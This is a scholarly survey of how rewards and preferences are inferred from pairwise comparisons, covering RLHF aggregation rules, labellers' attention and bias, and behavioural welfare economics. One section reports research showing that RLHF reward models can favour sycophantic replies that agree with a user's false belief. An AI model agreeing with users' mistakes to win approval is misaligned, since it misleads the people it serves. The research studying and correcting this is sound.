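The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. By the Hoeffding rule used earlier for repeated answers, about 150,000 answers comparing it with another summary would be enough for 95% confidence that the majority favours it. Those answers would establish the order by win rate, which ranks the medium summary first despite its having the lowest average reward.

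Borda counts favour replies that many people find acceptable, which may suit a developer who wants a compromise. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues note the classic objection that Borda counts can reward bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Answers about a new reply can also change the Borda order of the existing replies. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one group of labellers gives reply A a reward of 6 and reply B a reward of 1, while an equally large group gives them 3 and 9. B wins the direct comparison with 50.2% of the pooled answers. If the developer adds a reply C that both groups give a reward of 2, C loses to A 86% of the time and to B 63% of the time. These wins lift A's Borda count above B's, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. New pairs could only make the order finer if the answers came from a single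 consistent labeller, but here they reverse an existing ranking.

The mix of replies in the data has a similar effect. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, or 20%, they could change the Borda order of the answer options just by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 of them the top option changed. The estimates assume a particular model of choice, so they show how sensitive the method can be but don't measure how often real chatbot rankings would change.

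This is a practical problem because a language model may word the same answer in many ways, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that the number of variants can affect the rewards. If developers first replace each pair's votes with the majority choice, the fitted rewards instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. Under either rule, the three-person cycle produces a tie, as coin-flip labels would.

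### Sets of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues handle disagreement by fitting a weighted set of reward functions instead of a single order. They aim for the set to be pairwise calibrated, which means that if 70% of annotators prefer one reply to another, reward functions with 70% of the total weight rank that reply higher. Estimating these shares requires several annotations per pair, but not knowing who gave which answer.

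The number of reward functions needed to keep the average squared error in the shares below ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known shares, so Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use an approximate method. They fit one reward model, then train the next on the remaining differences between the predictions and the annotators' shares.

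Tests on four data sets, including one with simulated preferences, used sets of up to eight models. Sets of two to four models were already better calibrated on new prompts than any single reward function that always predicts the same winner for a pair. This comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model that predicts percentages, so it doesn't show how much a set would improve on one.

Calibration also doesn't identify the mix of preference orders in the population. In the opening example, a set with the orders ABC and CBA and a set with BAC and CAB are both perfectly calibrated. A system that offered the top reply of each reward function would show replies A and C with the first set, and B and C with the second. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine the true mix of preferences, or how many people would choose each reply when offered more than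 two. Their method preserves the observed amount of disagreement about each pair, which a single order would hide, but it relies on a guess about which opinions on different pairs are held by the same people.

### Knowing who gave each answer

Labeller identities provide some of this missing information. Even an anonymous code linking two answers from the same person would distinguish the ABC/CBA population from the BAC/CAB population. Shirali and colleagues show that such linked answers can also be used to estimate how much preferences vary between people. They use this estimate to correct Direct Preference Optimization. This approximate correction brings the result closer to the order by average reward.

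With more information, a developer can find the order by average reward exactly. Suppose the developer knows every labeller's type, all types are equally common, and one person of each type judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if all types agree, the odds that they agree on A are

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(n × average reward gap)

where n is the number of types. The unanimous answers therefore identify the average gap, though they may be rare. With ten types and a pair on which each is equally likely to choose either reply, only about one judgement in 500 is unanimous.

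Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. With more than three types, any such method that reliably finds the best model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging them avoids the waste, but requires enough answers from every type.

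To measure the benefit, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels matched the order by average reward in 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. Pooling therefore lost much less in this case than the worst-case theorems allow. The researchers obtained unanimous labels by redrawing the simulated answers to each pair until all three types agreed, which could require many more answers with human annotators.

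Developers often don't know the types in advance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden types while training a separate model for each. Shirali and colleagues caution that identifying the types this way requires further assumptions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so sorting people by demographic group may not work.

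If each labeller answers enough questions consistently, a researcher who knows who gave each answer can recover a separate order for every person, as fine as if that person had been the only labeller. Knowing who gave each answer doesn't determine how to combine these orders. Even if the researcher is certain that three people have the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the researcher has to choose between declaring a tie, comparing strengths of preference and giving each person a different model.

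## Labellers with limited attention or systematic bias

A labeller with a fixed preference order can still give misleading answers if her errors follow a pattern. She may overlook the same kind of flaw every time, or favour longer replies. Even with unlimited answers about every pair, how much of her order a researcher can identify depends on what they know about her errors.

### Scale, gaps and order

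Two extra numbers in the Bradley–Terry model can represent such errors:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

Here p is the share of answers in which the labeller picks A over B, so the left-hand side is the log odds of choosing A. The rationality parameter β determines how strongly she responds to the reward gap. The default η is a bias towards one option for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as appearing first. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

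If she picks A 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, and many explanations fit. Three of them are:

| Rationality parameter β | Default η | Reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |

No number of repeated answers would show which row is right.

If there are no defaults and β is the same for every pair, the researcher loses only the scale of the rewards. The scale still matters in RLHF, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

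If β varies from pair to pair, the researcher also can't rank the gaps by size. If the labeller picks C over D 62% of the time, the gap is about 0.5 with β = 1 but about 5 with β = 0.1. Her majority answer on each pair still gives the right order.

Defaults can reverse the order. In the last row of the table, the labeller would value B more if she judged only what matters to her, but the pull towards A makes her choose A 73% of the time.

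### When attention varies between pairs

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses rational inattention to explain why β might vary. In this economic theory, people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If each unit of information about a pair takes effort κ, the difference in value is multiplied by 1/κ in the labeller's log odds, so β is low where checking takes a lot of effort. The labeller also leans towards whichever option she would have expected to choose before looking closely, which produces a default. The theory gives this formula only under certain conditions, but Xing uses it more widely as a simplified model.

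Labellers can therefore split evenly either because two replies are about equally good or because one is much better in a way they rarely notice. Suppose two replies to a medical question read equally well, but one gives a dangerous dose in its fifth paragraph. If labellers skim, their votes might split 52–48, and a Bradley–Terry model would give the replies nearly equal scores.

Uneven attention can also leave no reward function that fits. Xing proves that one fits exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared options. In the following version of an example from the paper, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults:

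| Pair | True reward gap | β | Share choosing the first option | Share predicted by the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.4, but the direct comparison of A and C gives 0.4. If the labeller compares the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although A is the best option and most labels are correct for every pair. Fitted rewards follow win rates, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%. B's win rate is higher because its comparison with C is easy.

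The result also depends on how often the researcher asks about each pair, as it does with any data that the model doesn't fit. If the labeller compared A and B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model would rank A first. Xing shows that when the log odds are small, the fit approaches a least-squares solution weighted by these frequencies.

In this example, the researcher could recover the order by switching to the Kemeny-minimising estimator, because ABC contradicts fewer answers than any other order. But no method could recover the gaps between the rewards. Xing proves that, without defaults, every set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each unevenly split pair fits the data equally well. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit if the labeller paid very little attention to comparisons with A. For an evenly split pair, the researcher can't even tell which option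 has the higher reward, because the labeller might have paid no attention to the comparison.

Xing shows that if the researcher allows for defaults of any size, every possible set of rewards fits the data, including one that reverses the true order. Neither a more flexible reward model nor more answers of the same kind can solve this problem.

Xing tested for cycles in 57,477 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, who compared replies from 64 language models. After leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had a connected set of 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In 2,000 simulations where one score per model set the odds of each vote, chance produced an average of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

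The votes departed from a single score, but only by about 0.003 bits per vote, and part of that was noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the departure was no longer significant at the 5% level. The votes also came from many people judging many prompts, so the cycles could reflect disagreement between users instead of uneven attention.

### How much an answer reveals

Limited attention also raises the number of answers needed to establish an order. Suppose the researcher knows β, knows that there is no default, and wants to find out whether the reward gap is δ or −δ. Xing proves that any method with an error risk of at most q needs at least this many independent answers:

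n ≥ 4(1 − 2q)² / (βδ)²

For a gap of 1 and an error risk of 5%, this gives at least 4 answers if β is 1, 324 if β is 0.1 and 32,400 if β is 0.01. A real study could need more. If β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

A related bound covers the choice between M equally likely reward functions:

P(wrong choice) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ + ln 2) / ln M

dₜ is an upper limit on how much answer t can help distinguish any two candidates, and it shrinks in proportion to β² when β is small. For 1,000 candidates and a 10% risk of error, the dₜ must add up to at least 5.5. If β is 0.1 and no candidate has a gap larger than 1 in any pair, each dₜ is at most 0.005, so the researcher needs at least 1,100 answers. This bound holds even if the researcher uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

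This matters for methods that ask labellers about the pairs where a reward model is least certain. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, an answer is most informative about the gap when labellers split evenly. But if the split comes from inattention, each answer is nearly random and gives almost no information about which reply is better. A developer who keeps choosing such pairs could spend the budget on comparisons that labellers can't judge. Xing's analysis supports making the important difference easier to see, which raises β. In the medical example, someone could check the doses and show the labeller the result.

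### Labellers who favour agreement

The cycle test can't detect every bias. Suppose each reply has its own bonus for length or a familiar format, and β is the same for all pairs. Xing points out that a reward function then fits the answers exactly, but its rewards include the bonuses. If an accurate short reply has a true reward of 1, an inaccurate long one has a true reward of 0, and the long one gets a length bonus of 2, the labeller picks the accurate reply 27% of the time, and the fitted model ranks the inaccurate reply first.

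Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study such a bias in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is sycophantic to agree rather than answer that the capital is Canberra. The bias favours whatever the user believes, so it could favour opposite views on the same issue for different users.

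They define the labellers' bias on a prompt as the average log odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. So with unlimited answers, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the bias is positive. If the model doesn't fit exactly, the bias must also be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

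Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward.

Labellers may favour agreement because they find an agreeing reply more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies.

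When training pushes the language model only slightly towards higher rewards, the difference in mean rewards determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. With stronger training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average. A starting model that almost never agrees with the false belief changes little in either case.

Shapira and colleagues tested for the effect by adding mistaken suggestions to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-reward reply from a larger set of a language model's replies increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted effect of a biased reward, but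 the experiment didn't measure the labellers' bias on these prompts, so the scores could also reflect how the reward models generalise.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest change that keeps the trained model from agreeing more often than the starting model. To apply the penalty, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and which replies agree with them, and the labellers' choices don't provide that information.

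### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a more general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

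Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

The same holds for pairwise comparisons. Suppose a labeller always picks A over B, B over C and A over C. Three very different descriptions fit:

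| Planner | Rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher reward | 2, 1, 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower reward | −2, −1, 0 |
| Indifferent to rewards: picks the letter that comes first in the alphabet | 0, 0, 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct these three descriptions for any behaviour, even intransitive behaviour. Their rational description gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This works because the reward can depend on the situation, which for a labeller includes the pair in front of her.

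Scientists often use Occam's razor, preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Given such a program for the true pair, one can run the planner on the reward function to produce the behaviour, then add a few lines to turn that behaviour into any of the three descriptions. The shortest program for each description is therefore at most slightly longer than the true pair's. The same reasoning applies to every other pair that fits, so all three are among the simplest.

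An observer who relies on simplicity alone also can't distinguish the true planner and reward function from their exact opposites, because reversing both takes only two minus signs and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The observer could therefore conclude that the person wants the reverse of what she wants. Counting the program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't solve the problem.

These results depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps that build the alternatives are short. They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. Their evidence includes disagreement among people from different cultures about what counts as rational.

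The theorem doesn't rule out inferring preferences once the observer makes an assumption about the planner. Assuming that right answers are more common than wrong ones is enough to exclude the anti-rational labeller and the labeller who ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting well on a preference, and observed choices can't establish them.

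Information about how someone reaches a decision may help show what they prefer. In one example, Alice holds strong cards in a poker game against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect to lose because he has been betting confidently. She calls in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would reveal the difference, provided an observer knew what each step meant to her.

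### What a third option can reveal

Another way to separate preference from bias is to assume a specific model of how they combine. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a person deliberates with probability α and then always picks the best option. Otherwise, she chooses intuitively, and the chance of each option is proportional to a weight that reflects qualities such as familiarity or how easily it comes to mind. The probability that she picks x from a set S is

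P(x from S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of the weights in S) + α if x is the best option in S

In the model, the labeller's preference is the order she uses when deliberating. Pairwise frequencies may not identify this order. The two explanations below produce the same frequencies, and in both she deliberates 20% of the time. In the first, adapted from their example, her order is ABC, and the intuitive weights of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 3. In the second, her order is BCA and the weights are equal.

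| Options offered | Choices if her order is ABC | Choices if her order is BCA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 40%, B 60% | A 40%, B 60% |
| A and C | A 40%, C 60% | A 40%, C 60% |
| B and C | B 60%, C 40% | B 60%, C 40% |
| A, B and C | A 31%, B 34%, C 34% | A 27%, B 47%, C 27% |

The majority answers suggest the order BCA, which puts her favourite option, A, last if the first explanation is right. No number of pairwise comparisons would reveal the mistake, but offering all three options together would.

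Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from all sets of two and three options identify the order, the probability of deliberation and the relative weights. They compare the odds between two options before and after a third is added. Adding an option reduces the others' shares of intuitive choices, but the best option still receives every deliberate choice, so its odds against each of the others rise. When C is added, the odds of A against B rise from 0.67 to 0.92 under the first explanation and fall to 0.57 under the second.

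The remaining two options can be ranked in a similar way. When the labeller compares B only with C, B benefits from deliberation if she prefers it to C. Adding A removes that benefit, so the odds of B against C fall. The original example also has a fourth option, D, with the same weight as B and C. She chooses A least often in every pair that includes it and in both observed sets of three that include it, but the model predicts that she will choose A most often from all four, 28% of the time against 24% for each of the others.

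To use this method, the researcher has to assume that deliberation is equally likely for every set of options and never leads to a mistake. The intuitive weights must also stay the same when the options change. If a third reply made the labeller tired and less likely to deliberate, the odds could shift for reasons unrelated to her preference. Measuring these shifts also requires many repeated choices, which most preference data sets lack.

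### Known biases and learned biases

A person's bias can make their behaviour more informative if the researcher knows exactly what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people in small, randomly generated environments and tried to infer their rewards from their actions. The study tested eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. With a correct model of the person and enough data, seven of the eight, at some level of intensity, revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did.

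One of their simulations shows why. A driver with one of four reward functions merges into traffic. The functions differ partly in how much they value speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she values speed enough, but otherwise merges normally. Identifying the right reward function takes 1.39 nats of information (a nat is a unit similar to a bit). The three-step driver's behaviour provided 0.70 nats, and the seven-step driver's provided 0.004.

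A known bias could reveal the size of reward gaps in pairwise comparisons. Suppose a labeller makes no random mistakes but always adds a bonus of 2 to the longer reply. Without the bonus, her choice of the shorter reply would show only that she prefers it. If the researcher knows about the bonus, the same choice shows that the shorter reply's reward is higher by more than 2. If the bonus instead depended on the difference in length, the researcher could vary the lengths to measure the gap more closely.

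The benefit depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as someone who only made random errors, the inferred rewards could be worse than their initial guess, which didn't use the person's behaviour at all. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than this standard assumption. All of this evidence comes from simulated actions with known rewards, so it doesn't show how well anyone could model the biases of real labellers. Skalse and Abate argue that, outside very narrow tasks, no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate.

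A researcher who doesn't know a labeller's bias could try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. An observer who assumed only random error couldn't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. Watching the student do other tasks with known goals could reveal a habit of underestimating.

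Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan. In one version, they trained it on tasks whose reward functions they knew, then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second version, they had no such tasks and instead assumed that people plan almost optimally. In both versions, they also assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may have different habits in different areas.

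Learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing exact calculations with a neural network. The problem remained very difficult even when some rewards were known. These results suggest combining data with existing knowledge about human biases.

For pairwise comparisons, the known tasks could be test questions where the researcher already knows which reply is better. If a labeller often chose longer replies with factual errors on these questions, the researcher could estimate the effect of length and correct the labeller's other answers for it. But this would work only if length affected the labeller the same way on questions without a known answer. A labeller might resist padding in arithmetic but be impressed by it in an essay.

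### Response times

Response times can add information that choices don't contain. Xing analysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons, each time choosing which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in every comparison. The gaps ranged from zero to three steps in either direction.

On average, people took 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap in closeness was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, which is still so little that a researcher would have to combine many response times to estimate a gap accurately.

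In these choices, β, which multiplies the gap in the log odds, also varied between participants, from 0.45 for the least sensitive to 2.70 for the most sensitive. If annotators differ this much and judge different pairs, β will vary across the pooled data even if each annotator's β is the same for every pair.

Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that labellers fail to notice. Suppose choices split evenly on each of two pairs, but a labeller takes 2.2 seconds on the first and 1.4 on the second. If her speed depends only on the true gap, the second pair is not a near-tie. This inference fails if she was quick because she didn't look carefully, or if an unnoticed difference slows her down as much as a tie would. The researcher must therefore assume that response time tracks the true gap even when choices don't. The experiment with bars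 can't test this assumption because participants could see the relevant difference in every comparison.

Eye movements might help to measure defaults. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step in the true gap. If looking longer caused the choice, a researcher could subtract this effect. But people may also look longer at the option they are already about to choose, in which case subtracting it would remove part of their preference.

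Judging chatbot replies takes much longer than comparing two bars, and response time also depends on the length of the text and the annotator's reading speed. This may be one reason response times didn't improve the reward models that Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref. A developer who wanted to use response times would first need to check, on pairs with known reward gaps, that annotators answer faster when the gap is larger, including on pairs where the important difference is easy to miss.

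## Welfare orders built from a person's conflicting choices

Some welfare economists take a person's choices as given, including those that conflict, and ask which rankings the choices still support. Unlike researchers who correct for a labeller's errors, they don't assume that the person has one true preference that errors distort. Their new data are mostly choices made in new circumstances, such as another time of day or a different default, or more choices made in circumstances they have already observed.

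### Ranking only what the choices agree on

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) describes a cafeteria customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is in the line. She takes chocolate or a banana depending on where the cafeteria puts them. Under Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, chocolate and bananas both rank above liquorice, but neither ranks above the other.

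The relation ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances and the size of the menu. If she once picks y from a menu of thirty options that includes x, then x doesn't rank above y. Only situations in the "welfare-relevant domain" count, which are those the economist is willing to take guidance from.

Bernheim and Rangel use an example to explain why they refuse to overrule choices. A person chooses x over y when the moment comes, but would have chosen y over x the day before. Some economists would trust the earlier choice, because temptation had not yet affected it. Others would trust the later one, because people may properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. The choices can't settle this, and neither can asking the person which one to respect, because she would have to answer in advance, and the dispute is about whether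 choices made in advance deserve more weight.

Therefore, if the person chooses y from a menu in the domain, Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks nothing else on that menu above y. They prove that no other relation with this property is as fine. Theirs leaves out the ranking of x above y only if the person chose y at some point when x was available, so any relation that included this ranking would contradict that choice.

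In a 2016 restatement of the theory, Bernheim adds the psychological reason that people may have no overall ranking until they have to choose, and may weigh considerations differently depending on the circumstances. Two conflicting choices could then both be sound judgements. The economist Robert Sugden has objected that the approach still treats people as if they had hidden, consistent preferences. Thoma replies that it need not assume such preferences if a person's interests consist of her desires about what the options offer, which may not add up to a complete order.

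### More circumstances, fewer rankings

If x ranks above y across a set of circumstances, the person never chooses y when x is available in any of them, so x also ranks above y in every subset. Adding circumstances can therefore remove rankings but not add them.

Suppose a customer chooses among bananas, chocolate, nuts and liquorice, and her choices follow a consistent order in each of four displays. In each row of the table, the economist counts one more display than in the row before.

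| Display added | Her order in that display | Rankings on which all displays so far agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shelf | Banana, chocolate, nuts, liquorice | All 6 |
| Chocolate by the till | Chocolate, banana, nuts, liquorice | 5 (banana and chocolate now unranked) |
| Nuts at eye level | Nuts, banana, chocolate, liquorice | 3 (each of the others above liquorice) |
| Liquorice labelled "bestseller" | Liquorice, banana, chocolate, nuts | None |

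The customer never contradicts herself within a display, but after the fourth display the relation does not rank any options. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices might be almost useless as a guide if the domain included every conceivable situation. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) make the same point as a criticism in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, arguing that the relation is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow.

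The two-sentence proof assumes that the economist knows what the person would choose in every relevant circumstance. If the economist has observed only some of these choices, another observation can add a ranking. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, follow Manzini and Mariotti in ranking x above y only if the person has chosen x at least once when y was available, and has never chosen y when x was available. Without the requirement of at least one such choice, two options that had never appeared together would each rank above the other. The first choice between two options therefore adds a ranking. If the person later chooses the other option when both are available, that choice removes the ranking permanently.

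Even slight inconsistency eventually removes a ranking. Suppose a person chooses x over y 95% of the time, and her choices are independent. The probability that she chooses x all of the first 10 times is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For the first 100 times, it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Given 100 such pairs, the relation would rank all of them after one observation of each, about 60 after ten, and on average fewer than one after a hundred.

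About five of the rankings after the first observation would also put the less popular option on top. An economist who relied on majority choices would get the opposite result from the same data, because after 100 observations the majority would almost certainly favour x.

With unlimited observations, the economist would identify the unambiguous choice relation exactly, because it would exclude every pair in which the person has some chance of choosing either option. Until then, the estimate is too fine for the pairs the economist has observed. Whether losing those rankings matters depends on why the person chose y 5% of the time. If she picks y whenever it comes first on the list, her choices really conflict. If she sometimes presses the wrong button, a few slips have erased a clear preference, and the economist would have to identify and exclude them to recover it.

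### When pairwise choices form a cycle

The relation also depends on the size of the menus. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with three options and four menus:

| Options offered | Choice |
|---|---|
| a and b | a |
| b and c | b |
| a and c | c |
| a, b and c | a |

If the economist sees only the choices from the three pairs, a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a. Every option has another above it, so none is best. Adding the choice from the full menu removes the ranking of c above a, because the person chose a when c was available. But a doesn't rank above c either, because she chose c when offered only those two.

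The remaining rankings put a above b and b above c. They contain no cycle, and a is the only option with nothing above it, so losing a ranking has made the relation usable. It isn't a partial order, though, because transitivity would require a to rank above c.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the welfare order cannot contain a cycle if the domain includes every finite menu. Suppose there were a cycle, and the person faced a menu of all the options in it. Each option would rank below another on the menu, so by definition she would never choose it. But she has to choose something. Pairwise comparisons never include that menu, so a study that uses only pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle however many answers it collects.

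Larger menus can also create conflicts. In another of their examples, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, someone takes strawberry jam whenever the alternatives are one other flavour or no jam, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. Under the relation, either strawberry jam or no jam could be best on the long menu. An economist who trusts simple decisions more could count only choices between pairs, but the resulting relation might then contain cycles.

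### How much small inconsistencies matter

Many inconsistencies concern how much of one thing a person would give up for another. In an example from Bernheim, the least someone would accept for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on the circumstances. The object therefore ranks above $2 and below $6, but the relation doesn't rank it against $4. If the range were $3.99 to $4.01, only sums within a cent of $4 would be unranked against the object.

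Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows that even narrow ranges can matter when an economist compares policies that affect many people. An allocation is a division of goods among people, and it is Pareto optimal if no other feasible allocation is better for everyone. Using a similar relation, Mandler finds that slight variation in people's preferences across circumstances can make every allocation Pareto optimal. More generally, so many allocations are optimal that the economist can't choose between policies that differ only slightly and has no reason to respond to a small distortion.

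Suppose Ann values an apple at 1.00 pears and Ben values one at 1.01. If Ann has apples and Ben has pears, they both gain when she sells him an apple for 1.005 pears. Now suppose each values an apple at anything from 0.99 to 1.02 pears, depending on how the fruit is displayed. Ann is sure to gain under every display only if she gets more than 1.02 pears for her apple, and Ben only if he pays less than 0.99. The same problem arises if Ben sells to Ann. No trade is unambiguously better for both, so every way of dividing the fruit between them is Pareto optimal.

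Bernheim and Rangel prove a more reassuring result about small anomalies. As choices come closer to those of someone who maximises a fixed utility function, the sets of options ranked above and below any given option converge to the sets that standard economics would give. Any limit of Pareto-optimal allocations is also Pareto optimal in the standard sense. In the fruit example, if Ann's value varied only from 0.998 to 1.002 and Ben's only from 1.008 to 1.012, selling an apple for 1.005 pears would again be better for both.

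The two results are compatible because "small" means something different in each. A range of 0.03 pears is small compared with the value of an apple, but it is three times the original difference between Ann and Ben. The trade they miss is worth only a hundredth of a pear in total. Bernheim and Rangel, responding to an earlier paper by Mandler, accept that inconsistent choices enlarge the set of optimal allocations, but this doesn't trouble them as long as the anomalies are small.

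A modest bias can add up over time. Bernheim and Rangel analyse a person with present bias, who discounts in the ordinary way and also reduces the weight of everything after the current period by a fixed proportion. Suppose the periods are days, the proportion is 5%, and she is choosing today between two rewards that would both arrive in 30 days. She would take the larger one.

But the domain includes every possible sequence of decisions, and in some of them she would be tempted each day to swap the later reward for a slightly smaller immediate one. Foreseeing this, she might settle for the smaller reward at the start. Under their formula, if she consumes nothing else, one reward ranks above the other only if it gives her at least 1/0.95^29, or about 4.4, times as much utility. With such numbers, they say, the relation may be useful for judging short-term procrastination but not for judging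 retirement saving.

### Leaving out suspect choices

An economist can make the relation finer by excluding choices, because a smaller domain supports at least as many rankings. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. These visitors don't want to be hit, so their decision to step out is a poor guide to their preferences.

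Bernheim defines a mistake without referring to a true preference. A choice is a mistake if the person characterised the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her and is willing to choose a different one when she understands them. For example, Norma can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She has seen inside both but now thinks the yellow box holds bananas, so she takes it. If she also likes pears better than apples, she has made the right choice for the wrong reason, but if she would take the red box after looking inside again, her choice was a mistake.

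Regret alone wouldn't prove this, because she might judge the fruit differently once she has it. It would be stronger evidence if she said she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the apples.

Economists can test for such misunderstandings directly. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi compared what people would pay for pairs of equivalent investments. In Bernheim's illustration of their method, one asset is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded for 15 days. The other pays $24 after 15 days. The two are worth the same after rounding, so someone who would pay different amounts for them is responding to the description. That conflict doesn't show which choice to exclude. If he also fails a test on compound interest, economists have a reason to exclude his choices about the first asset and keep those about the second.

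Bernheim criticises Chetty, Looney and Kroft's study of sales taxes for skipping this step. They found that shoppers bought less when the price tags included tax than when the shop added it at the till. In effect, they treated the choices made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the taxes. Seeing the tax on the tag might instead have changed what shoppers cared about at that moment, for instance by reminding them that some of their money would go to the government.

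Another approach is to keep only choices that fit together. For the person with present bias, Bernheim and Rangel count decisions in which she commits to a whole plan at once and exclude those she makes in stages. With an ordinary budget for spending and saving, the only plan that then remains optimal is the one she would choose at the start. They admit they have no general test for how much coherence to require, because any single choice is coherent on its own.

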